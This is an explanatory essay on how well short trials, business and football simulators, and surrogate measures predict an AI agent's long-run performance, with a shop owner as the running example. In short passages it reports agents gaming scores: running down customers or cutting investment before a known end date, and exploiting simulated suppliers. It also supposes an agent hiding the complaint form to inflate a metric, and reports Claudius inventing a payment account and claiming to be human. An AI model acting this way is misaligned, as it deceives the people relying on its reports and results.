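An owner choosing between agents may not mind that they all get worse over time, as long as the one that starts out best stays the best. The table ranks the models that Jin and colleagues tested in their simplest harness. The first column gives the scores they list for SWE-bench Pro, another set of software-repair tasks.

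| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Correct earlier fixes | Its own earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% (1st) | 64.5% (3rd) | 40.5% (5th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% (2nd) | 69.1% (1st) | 49.0% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.1% (3rd) | 64.0% (4th) | 43.0% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.4% (joint 4th) | 61.8% (joint 5th) | 41.8% (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.4% (joint 4th) | 42.8% (7th) | 29.6% (7th) |
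| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.2% (6th) | 61.8% (joint 5th) | 36.5% (6th) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.4% (7th) | 64.8% (2nd) | 45.1% (2nd) |

Between the first and last columns, Claude Opus 4.7 falls from first to fifth and GPT-5.4-nano rises from last to second. Most of the reordering already appears in the middle column, where the agents haven't inherited any of their own mistakes, so it must come from the different tasks, harnesses or settings rather than from longer work. Between the middle and last columns, the top two and the bottom two keep their order. The models in between swap places, but their scores are so close that chance could easily explain it.

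Mittal's results show a larger reversal on the hidden-chain task. With four links, GPT-4o-mini always succeeded and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time. With sixteen links, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 33%. But there were perhaps only 15 attempts at each length, so the sixteen-link rates would represent one success for GPT-4o-mini and five for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also appears to improve as the task gets longer, which is more likely noise than ability.

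The reversal Wang and colleagues found between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini is somewhat better evidence, because it persisted as the tasks got even longer. None of this shows that short tests usually pick the wrong agent. A large lead on short tasks seems fairly likely to survive on longer tasks of the same kind, but a lead of a few points is a poor reason to prefer one agent for a year's work.

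### Recovery and budgets

The product rule treats every failed stage as final, but agents sometimes go back and fix their mistakes. If the agent with an 80% success rate per repair later corrected half of its failures, each repair would end up working 90% of the time. The agent would then complete all four repairs 66% of the time instead of 41%, for a residual of −0.47.

Deng and colleagues saw agents repair things they had broken earlier, but not often enough to prevent the overall decline. Continuing from earlier work also made some tasks easier. Around the middle of a project, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they started fresh, because they already knew the code. In *ChainSWE*, keeping the earlier conversation raised GPT-5.5's success per bug from 42.2% to 46.8%, while the other six models gained little or nothing.

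Better software around the model may prevent some failures. For example, it could rerun old tests after every change and undo any change that breaks one. Desai and colleagues had a language model review 526 failed runs, and it found signs of inadequate checking in all but two. This suggests that better checks could help a lot, although a reviewer who knows that a run failed can easily say the agent should have checked more carefully.

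Separate stages can also look easier because the agent has more time for them. Nearly a third of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified were timeouts, and an agent that gets a new time limit at every stage is less likely to run out. Suppose each attempt at a repair works one time in three, and the agent can tell whether it has worked. With four attempts per repair, it succeeds on 80% of single repairs, so the product rule predicts 41% for all four. Its success in the full run depends on the total number of attempts:

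| Total attempts in the full run | Success on all four repairs | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 83% | −0.70 |

This example has no history effects. With eight attempts, the full run has half as many as the separate tests allowed, so the residual is positive. With sixteen, it has the same number, but the agent can use attempts left over from an easy repair on a difficult one, so the residual is negative. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the full run with separate stages under both an equal budget per stage and an equal total budget.

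### What a better short test would need

A short test can catch accumulated damage only if it starts from a state that already contains some. Benchmark designers often filter such states out. For instance, *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well a system condenses an agent's working history partway through long runs, but it draws only on tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts. This makes it easier to tell whether condensing did harm, but it excludes most of the states in which an agent has gone wrong.

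To test for September, the owner could have the agent run many simulated shops from January and save a complete copy of each at the end of August, including its notes, emails, unpaid bills and the text in the model's context. She would then pick copies at random, without excluding shops that were doing badly, and have the agent run each one twice for a few weeks, once with the records as they were and once after somebody had corrected them. The difference in results would show how much the agent's earlier mistakes were hurting its performance. The scoring would have to cover old obligations, such as a refund the agent promised in March, as well as new work.

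Each short test now takes only weeks, but somebody has to produce the long runs first. And when a new model comes out, the saved shops will contain the old model's mistakes. They can still show how the new agent copes with a mess, but not how often it makes one, and the owner needs both figures:

success = (share of clean states × success from clean states) + (share of flawed states × success from flawed states)

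If an agent gets through September 95% of the time from clean records and 50% of the time from flawed ones, its overall rate is 86% when a fifth of the shops have flawed records and 68% when three-fifths do.

A faster option is to plant errors, as Sinha and colleagues did. The owner could put a wrong delivery time in the agent's notes and see whether the agent checks it before ordering the Christmas stock. She could run that test a hundred times in an afternoon, with a different error each time. But she would be choosing the errors, and the agent may spot hers more easily than its own, which the same model has already accepted once.

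## Do simulated businesses and markets show how an agent performs over months?

A simulator can supply the long runs that such tests need, because a simulated month takes minutes or hours. The owner can also watch a whole simulated year before she decides, although the conditions in that year, including those in December, are based on what the simulator's designers imagined.

### Five hundred days at a software company

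*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, an invented company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Each simulated week, the agent can set prices, buy advertising, fund product development and customer support, add computing capacity, and negotiate with large customers. It can also search 19 tables of company records.

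The harm from a bad decision often shows up late. Suppose the agent cuts support spending in week 10. Cash improves at once, but unresolved complaints build up and customer satisfaction, which the agent can't see directly, slowly declines. Customers who no longer find the product worth its price cancel when their next monthly bill is due. Their cancellations damage the company's reputation, so its advertising brings in fewer new customers. Meanwhile, a competitor keeps raising the quality that customers expect.

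Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. The table shows those three, four others, and a simple program that follows fixed rules. The days of bankruptcy are derived from the average survival times in the paper.

| Agent | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs | Day of bankruptcy |
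|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 385 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | about 190, both times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 | 243 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,000 | 1 of 3 | 412 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,000 | 1 of 3 | 258 |
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | | |

A four-month test would have ended before any of the seven bankruptcies in the table. It would still have identified some of the worst agents, such as Grok 4.20, which never lasted beyond day 59.

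The cash figures overstate the agents' typical performance, because each is the best of three runs. Someone using GPT-5.6 Sol to run a business would get only one run, and two of the model's three ended in bankruptcy. The fixed rules also had advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions in the same simulated world they used for the test, and kept the best. The rules also used a table of which advertising channels suit which customers, while the agents had to learn this for themselves. The agents' failure to beat the rules is therefore weaker evidence against the agents than it seems.

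### Do early results predict late ones?

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version and told the agents to maximize cash over that shorter period. No model finished above its starting balance. They conclude that most models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal. That is plausible, but it depends on whether a competent manager could have made a profit in 50 days. This isn't obvious, because costs come immediately and much of the revenue comes weeks later.

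The paper doesn't list the models' 50-day scores, so readers can't tell whether agents that do well over 50 days also do well over 500. Chen and colleagues have published logs of their runs, and someone could use them to compare each model's cash on day 50 of the long run with its final cash. But cash on day 50 of a long run isn't equivalent to a score from a 50-day run, because an agent with 500 days should be spending money on growth in the first 50.

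An early cash balance can be misleading. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the company lost more than a third of its money in the first month, leaving about $626,000 on day 30. GPT-5.5's balance could have misled in the other direction, since it reached $6.58 million partway through a run, but the model's only completed run ended with $33,000.

An agent's forecasts may be a better early sign. Each week, agents predicted their cash four weeks ahead. During the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than three of the weakest models. But these five models came from opposite ends of the ranking, so the comparison doesn't show that forecasts can distinguish between agents of similar ability.

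A football simulation gives more direct evidence on whether early rankings predict final ones. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run a club for 20 simulated years, buying players, negotiating contracts, and investing in facilities and young talent. The score combines trophies with growth in the club's value and the value of its squad. In one simulated world, the rank correlation with the final order (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.19 after five years and 0.78 after 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led at years five and ten but finished 12th. The eventual winner, Claude Fable 5, was fifth at year five.

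Five years of the football club's 20 would correspond to the end of March in the shop's year. If the shop were like the football club, its ranking at that point would be almost useless for predicting the final one. But with only 15 models, the correlation after five years could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The final ranking also depends partly on luck, which no early measurement could predict. For seven of the models, scores varied by about ten points or more either way across three simulated worlds, while the average scores of second and 12th place were only 13.5 points apart.

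How much the first months reveal also depends on the business. Chen and colleagues contrast their company with the one in Vending-Bench 2, where an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. There, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average, with fairly steady gains once it had found suppliers and products. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because they compare the average of five vending runs with a single run of their company, and averaging smooths out ups and downs. Still, early profits should be more informative when stock sells within days than when a business has to invest for months first.

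### From simulated vending machines to real shops

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version of the vending test, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs show that runs by the same model can differ greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock competently in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't get items into the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed formal notice that the business had closed, and then protested that it was still being charged fees. An owner who saw only one of these runs would have badly misjudged the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the job to a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

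In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into a real shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, and an earlier report covers the first. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people stocked the shelves.

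Claudius lost money in the first phase. It ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It bought metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. Employees talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. Anthropic also reports that for about a day the agent claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer, and that nobody knows exactly what triggered this.

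In the second phase, a newer model with better tools mostly avoided loss-making weeks. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the model, tools and instructions all changed, and some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, who had by then grown tired of pressing for deals. If so, the shop's first months would be a misleading guide to its later ones, because the early customers were unusually keen to cause trouble.

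The second phase also produced problems that a simulator's designers would have struggled to anticipate. Claudius was ready to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it set up the shop. Even this trial was somewhat artificial, because in the first phase Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent.

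*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office experiment led Andon Labs to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, one agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) reports that Backlund, one of the founders, said in April that the store was making a profit. A few weeks' profit is weak evidence of how the agent will perform over a three-year lease, particularly when the claim comes from a founder.

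*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes another agent, which ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These mistakes were funny and cost little, but a simulator that represents eggs only by their price and demand would not have revealed them.

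### Trading on a past that the model has read about

Testers can evaluate a trading agent by replaying real prices and news from the past and having the agent decide what to buy on each date. Replaying a year takes little time, but results over a short period depend mostly on luck, as they do for fund managers.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) presents FINSABER, a framework for retesting trading strategies over longer periods and more stocks. It compares one AI system, FinCon, with traditional rule-based strategies over FinCon's original test period, 5 October 2022 to 10 June 2023. Over about eight months, a strategy would need a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. US share prices also rose during that period, so a strategy that mostly held shares could have done well without any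 skill. FINSABER also uses rolling windows, which move the test period forward through the historical record to test each strategy in several different markets.

Testing on earlier periods also worsens look-ahead contamination, which occurs when a model has already read about the period on which it is tested. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, in the middle of FinCon's test period. A model trained on later text might avoid the bank's shares in a simulated February because it has read about the failure, even if it cannot judge banks. Hiding company names would help, but the news or the pattern of prices could still identify the companies.

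A little contamination can look like skill. Suppose an agent bets each month on whether the market will rise. It remembers the outcome of one month in ten from its training data and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. It will be right 55% of the time, and testing it on more of the same history won't reveal that memory raised its score.

The safest way to avoid contamination is to test only on dates after the model's training data end, ideally by having the agent trade live. But this leaves far less than the roughly 15 years of history that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs for an even chance of passing the 5% significance test.

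Replayed markets also don't react to the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that in StockBench, a trading benchmark, the agent's orders never move prices. This makes little difference for small trades in large companies, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that manages a large fund.

A simulated business can avoid look-ahead contamination if everything in it is invented. FM-Bench uses no real players or clubs, so a model's knowledge of football history doesn't help. But FM-Bench's code and the logs of CEO-Bench's runs are public, so future models may train on them and learn how those simulations work.

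### What a simulator rewards

A simulator's designers choose how to score agents, and their measure may differ from what an owner wants. CEO-Bench counts only final cash. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its number of customers fall to zero by day 420 and still got the second-highest score. Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run and came third. Running down the customer base may be a good plan for a company that closes on day 500. The shop owner expects to be in business the following January, so she would need a score that also counts customers, usable stock and unpaid obligations.

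FM-Bench's score partly deals with this by including the value of the club and its squad. But agents still know when the game will end, and the better ones cut back on slow investments as the end approaches. The winner went from 2.4 such decisions a season to 0.8. The same habit would harm a real club that kept playing after year 20. Testers could avoid rewarding it by keeping the end date secret.

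The designers of a simulation also decide what can go wrong in it. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single number for quality and leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising, so the score of an agent as careless about the law as Claudius would not suffer for it. When a language model plays one of the characters, agents may exploit its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues note that the simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward unrealistic promises that real suppliers would ignore.

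The choice of rivals also affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues tested the same 15 models against scripted clubs and then against one another. Against the scripted clubs, the four highest-scoring runs each held the league title without a break through year 20. When the models competed with one another, ten won the title at least once, and the reigning champion kept it in only two of 19 seasons. Kimi K2.6 fell from second place to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from their tables, is about 0.58. Some of that difference is luck, since the models competed in only one shared world. But a shop agent that does well against rivals with fixed prices may do much worse against rivals that respond.

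Rare shocks are especially hard to represent. CEO-Bench simulates surges in demand, economic cycles and sudden improvements by competitors, but it caps the size of those improvements, which rules out extreme ones. All its reported runs also use the same seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random events. Three runs therefore show more about how much the agent's behavior varies than about how it would cope with different random events.

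One big advantage of a simulator is that the tester can make rare events common. If the shop's main supplier fails on average once in ten years, three simulated years have only a 27% chance of including a failure. The owner could put one in every run and then weight the results by how likely she thinks a failure is. She would still have to guess that probability, and she couldn't include a disaster she hadn't thought of.

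### Checking a simulator against real outcomes

Project Vend shows that real shops bring problems that simulations miss, but one shop with a changing agent can't show whether a simulator ranks agents correctly. To test that, a tester would have to record simulated results for many agents that the designers hadn't used to tune the simulator, then put each agent in charge of a comparable real shop for a year. The tester should compare profits as well as rankings, because a simulator could put the agents in the right order and still predict twice the profit they actually make.

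The tester would need many shops. With only 30 agents, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.85. Luck would also limit the correlation. In the earlier model of monthly profit, a year's record has a weight of 0.75, so even a simulator that measured ability perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.87 (√0.75) with one year's real profits. The tester should also check whether the agents' scores on ordinary short benchmarks predict profits just as well, in which case the simulator adds nothing to the ranking.

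As a smaller check, the owner could feed the real agent's prices, orders and advertising from January into the simulator and see whether the simulated sales, returns and complaints match the real ones. A bad mismatch would be a good reason not to trust the simulator's results for December. A close match would be more encouraging, but it would cover only the conditions that arose in January, and the designers could have achieved it by adjusting the simulator to fit that month.

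## What can stand in for an outcome that arrives too late?

A one-month trial shows the owner only the rewards that arrive in that month. To see how much it leaves out, suppose the agent earns the same amount every day, and she values each day's earnings at a fraction g of the previous day's. If the work continues indefinitely, the share of its total value that arrives after day h is

unseen share = gʰ

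At g = 0.99, 74% of the value arrives after day 30. An owner with this g is very impatient and would value a dollar a year from now at less than three cents. If she instead discounts future money at 10% a year, 99% of the value arrives after day 30, and a trial would have to last more than seven years to cover half of it.

Rewards are rarely equal, though, and good management often costs money before it earns any. Suppose one agent earns $100 a day all year, while another loses $50 a day for 30 days as it pays for better photographs and product descriptions, then earns $200 a day. The first agent is $4,500 ahead after 30 days but $29,000 behind at the end of the year.

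If waiting costs too much, the owner has to rely on a surrogate, such as January's repeat orders.

### What makes an early measure good enough

Medical researchers have the same problem, because a trial that waits for patients to die can take many years. They would rather measure something sooner, called a surrogate, such as whether a tumor shrinks. The surrogate must do more than correlate with the late outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

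To make this usable, Prentice required the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome, a simplified version is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. In the shop, W is the choice of agent, S might be January's repeat orders, and Y is the year's profit. Once the owner knows the repeat orders, finding out which agent produced them shouldn't change her prediction of the profit.

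Whether a measure is a good surrogate for a later outcome depends on what is being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which work differently. Likewise, repeat orders might be a good surrogate when comparing two agents that differ only in how they treat customers, but a bad one when comparing agents that choose different suppliers.

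Even defining the measure can be hard. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to compare screening programs. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it are almost never fatal, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of death no longer depends on how she was screened.

### Predicting the year from January

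Prentice's criterion concerns whether there is a difference, but the owner also wants to know how large it is. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* how to estimate its size by combining several early measures. They use past cases to learn how these measures predict the late outcome, then apply that relationship to the new case.

Suppose a vendor has a full year of records from 200 similar shops, and a regression on them gives

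predicted profit = $20,000 + $1,000 × repeat orders − $2,000 × complaints

Repeat orders are counted per 100 January customers, and complaints per 100 January orders. The owner then randomly assigns her own January customers to her current agent or a new one.

| | Repeat orders | Complaints | Predicted profit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present agent | 20 | 4 | $32,000 |
| New agent | 26 | 5 | $36,000 |

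The new agent's six extra repeat orders add $6,000 and its extra complaint subtracts $2,000, so its index is $4,000 higher. The regression weights replace the owner's guess about how many repeat orders offset one complaint.

The estimate is right if three things hold:

- The comparison in January is fair, which random assignment ensures.
- The agent affects the year's profit only through repeat orders and complaints, and nothing unmeasured drives both those measures and the profit. This is the surrogacy assumption, and it implies Prentice's criterion.
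- A given number of repeat orders and complaints predicts the same profit in her shop as it did in the 200 others. Athey and colleagues call this comparability and note that earlier work rarely stated it.

January's data can't show whether the last two assumptions are true. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications when one data set lacks the late outcome and the other doesn't record the treatment. They also show that if surrogacy fails and the outcome could be any amount, the data are consistent with any true effect. But if comparability holds and the owner is sure that everything the agent does outside the two measures is worth at most $3,000, the index is off by at most $3,000.

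Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program from the 1980s that had assigned welfare recipients at random. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid those results and tried to estimate them from Riverside's first few quarters, using the relation between early and late employment in three other places.

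| Quarters of early data used | Effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was nearly right, while assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure. The result is encouraging, but the test chose six quarters by comparing the predictions with the known answer, so someone evaluating a new program wouldn't know when to stop collecting data. After three quarters, which are the same fraction of nine years as January is of a year, the index had found only two-thirds of the effect. A direct test also rejected surrogacy when the index used three quarters or fewer, because people in the program still did better than expected from their early records.

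### How the prediction goes wrong

The shop's index would miss any effect that bypasses both measures. Suppose the new agent has switched to a cheap supplier whose goods start to break in July, costing $9,000 in refunds. In January nothing has broken yet, so customers are still reordering and have no reason to complain. After the refunds, the new agent is $5,000 worse than the old one, though the index estimated that it was $4,000 better. More data on repeat orders won't reveal this. The owner needs to measure the goods directly, for example by paying someone to test a few until they break.

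The weights can also be wrong when something else affects both the early measure and the late outcome. Shops in rich neighborhoods probably get more repeat orders and make more profit for other reasons, such as customers who buy expensive things at Christmas. If that accounts for half of the $1,000 weight, an agent that wins six more repeat orders from the same customers adds only $3,000, and its lead falls to $1,000. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even when all of the treatment's effect passes through the early measures, and that it makes surrogate-based estimates too high.

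A new kind of agent may change what the measures mean. If earlier agents took two days to answer complaints, only angry customers would have bothered to write. An agent that answers within a minute may get many more complaints about small things that cost the shop little. If each complaint really cost $500 instead of $2,000, the new agent's lead would be $5,500, so the index would have underrated it. This problem is likely to be common with AI agents, because shops with a full year of results will usually have used older models.

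The agent may also pursue the measure itself. It could offer a $5 coupon for any second order placed before 31 January, or make the complaint form hard to find. If complaints fell from four to one only because the form was hard to find, the index would rise by $6,000 without any customer being better off. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online platforms. A company finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everybody a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity at seven days, but that activity no longer predicts activity at 60 days.

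Athey and colleagues suggest using several measures to limit gaming. Clickbait gets clicks, but people who click on it don't spend long on the seller's website, so measuring both clicks and time on the site is safer than counting clicks alone. The advice is good as long as at least one of the measures is hard to fake, because an agent that knows the formula can try to inflate all of them.

### More repeat orders, less profit

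A surrogate can even indicate the wrong direction for a treatment's effect. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves an early measure that is positively correlated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

Suppose the shop has 800 bargain hunters and 200 regulars. Bargain hunters who reorder in January each bring in $10 of profit over the year, regulars who reorder each bring in $200, and customers who don't reorder bring in nothing. The new agent offers large discounts but is careless with regulars.

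| | Present agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunters who reorder | 80 | 200 |
| Regulars who reorder | 120 | 80 |
| All repeat customers | 200 | 280 |
| Profit for the year | $24,800 | $18,000 |

Repeat customers rise by 40%, but profit falls by 27%. The owner was right that repeat orders are good, since in both groups a customer who reorders is worth more than one who doesn't. But repeat customers in her records are worth an average of $124 each, which would lead her to expect $34,720 from the new agent. The repeat customers it attracts are worth only about $64 each, so Prentice's criterion fails.

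Counting the two groups separately would completely fix the problem in this example, but the owner would have to realize in January that the groups matter.

Such reversals have happened on online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook ranked posts for some users with fewer penalties for low-quality content, including clickbait. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

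### How often do early results mislead?

Those cases are memorable partly because they are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that early and late effects usually have the same sign. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment whose result had switched from significant in one direction to significant in the other. The workshop's experts expected reversals mainly with changes to content quality, changes to pricing, and aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and an agent running a shop does two of these three things every day.

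The size of an effect is less stable than its sign. The effect of showing more ads on Pandora, a music service, could more than double between two months and a year. In a 21-month experiment there, predictions learned from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The largest direct test of a surrogate index comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 variations on the company's personalization algorithms. The researchers predicted each variation's average effect over 63 days from its first 14 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects fell into the same category (significantly positive, significantly negative or neither) about 95% of the time. Of the variations that Netflix would have launched based on the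 index, 79% were also clear successes at 63 days. These successes made up 65% of all the clear successes, and none of the variations selected using the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed with the roughly 79% of 63-day results that showed no significant effect. The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. The index gave "no clear effect" about 86.5% of the time, so it must have disagreed with at least 7.5% of the 63-day results, more than the 5% that 95% agreement allows.

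The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. Even if daily results were independent noise, the average over the first 14 days would have a correlation of 0.47 with the 63-day average. By the same reasoning, January's profit would have a correlation of 0.29 with the year's profit even if it were unrelated to profit in the other eleven months. The owner should therefore check how well January's profit predicts the total for February to December.

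Zhang and colleagues argue that the index is good enough for Netflix. Because it misses 35% of the successes, the company needs about 53% more experiments to find the same number, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. That argument works for a company that runs many small experiments and can tolerate being wrong about some of them. The shop owner is making one large decision, and she is trying to predict a year from a twelfth of it, whereas Netflix had data from more than a fifth of the period.

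Simple surrogates often do as well as elaborate ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that the early value of the outcome itself, such as January's profit as a surrogate for the year's, is hard to beat, at least for making the right decision. But they list exceptions, including radical changes to a product and cases where earning revenue now reduces customers' interest later. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found one such exception when it compared rules for choosing which customers to treat. Rules based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing practice. A surrogate index did better, and with more than a month of data, its estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

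Surrogate estimates also tend to look more precise than they are. A prediction from early measures leaves out much of the random variation in the real outcome, which narrows the confidence interval. The interval also doesn't allow for the chance that the assumptions are wrong, so an estimate of "$4,000, plus or minus $500" leaves out the risk that the supplier's goods will break in July.

### Cancer drugs approved on early results

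Drug regulators have used surrogates for decisions with much higher stakes. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug based on an early measure and requires further trials to confirm the benefit.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* followed 90 early-access approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one drug and one type of cancer. The FDA had verified the benefit in 51 cases, companies had withdrawn 16, and 23 were still undecided. The success rate among the settled cases was therefore 76%. But there was evidence that patients lived longer in only 27 of the 90 cases, with no such evidence in 30 and no answer yet in 33. So at least 24 of the 51 verified approvals had no demonstrated survival benefit.

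The figures can differ this much because a confirmatory trial may itself rely on a surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017 and found that for 23, every confirmatory trial used surrogate measures. A regulator can then confirm one early sign with another and never observe the outcome that patients care about.

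Cases still awaiting an outcome will probably turn out worse than those already decided. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, cancer drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.15 years to get from accelerated to regular approval, compared with 3.70 years for those that didn't. Counting only the decided cases therefore overstates the success rate. The same could happen with AI agents if vendors finish and publish their good year-long trials first.

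The other drugs may still have been useful. A trial can be too small to detect a survival benefit, and a drug can improve patients' lives without extending them. We also can't tell from the approvals how well the surrogates work for drugs in general, because the FDA approved only drugs that had done well on them. But a tumor can shrink without the patient benefiting. Prentice had already explained in 1989 that a treatment may have toxic effects that kill patients in ways unrelated to the tumor.

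A minor update to the shop's existing agent is like one of Netflix's small changes to a familiar product. Replacing a human manager with an agent is more like giving patients a new drug, because it can affect the result in many ways that nobody has measured.

### Checking forecasts before the answers are known

Consistency among an AI system's predictions is an early sign of competence specific to forecasting. If the system gives a 70% chance that a supplier will still be trading in 2030 and a 45% chance that it won't, we can tell before 2030 that at least one figure is wrong.

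*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) turns this into a score based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In the supplier example, the trader would sell the forecaster two bets, one on each outcome, for 70 cents and 45 cents. Each bet pays $1 if its outcome occurs, so the trader collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

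On questions whose answers had become known, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. The same comparison is not yet possible for another published set of questions, which resolve by 2028.

The correlation is a good reason to use consistency when comparing forecasters, but a weaker reason to train for it. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question and its opposite is perfectly consistent on those pairs without knowing anything. Stronger models may be better at both logic and forecasting, in which case making a weak model's answers consistent wouldn't make it much more accurate. The shop owner could use the check to reject an agent whose forecasts for supplier failures and refunds contradict each other, but she would learn much less from an agent passing it.

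### Scoring how an agent works

Testers can also score how an agent works, hoping that good habits lead to good results later. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models, each of which attempted 36 research and engineering tasks three times, with time limits of two to 12 hours. An automatic checker scored the agent's work repeatedly during each run. The paper used those scores and the run's log to calculate three measures: how quickly the agent found a strong approach, how reliably its changes worked, and how well it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks.

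These measures can distinguish between agents with similar results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro finished with average scores of 0.663 and 0.652 out of 1, but GPT-5.5 was better at making changes that worked, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did better on the measure of keeping gains and recovering.

Early scores can also be misleading. After the first scored attempt, Gemini-3.1-Pro had reached, on average, 84% of its best score in the run, while GPT-5.5 had reached only 45%. The two models finished level, but a test that stopped after that attempt would have put Gemini-3.1-Pro far ahead.

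A good recovery score can mean that little went wrong. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged only 2.5 scored rounds per run, which left few chances for a setback, and when setbacks occurred it recovered less well than any other model. In the shop, an agent that handled January's only dispute politely gives the owner almost no evidence of how it would handle ten.

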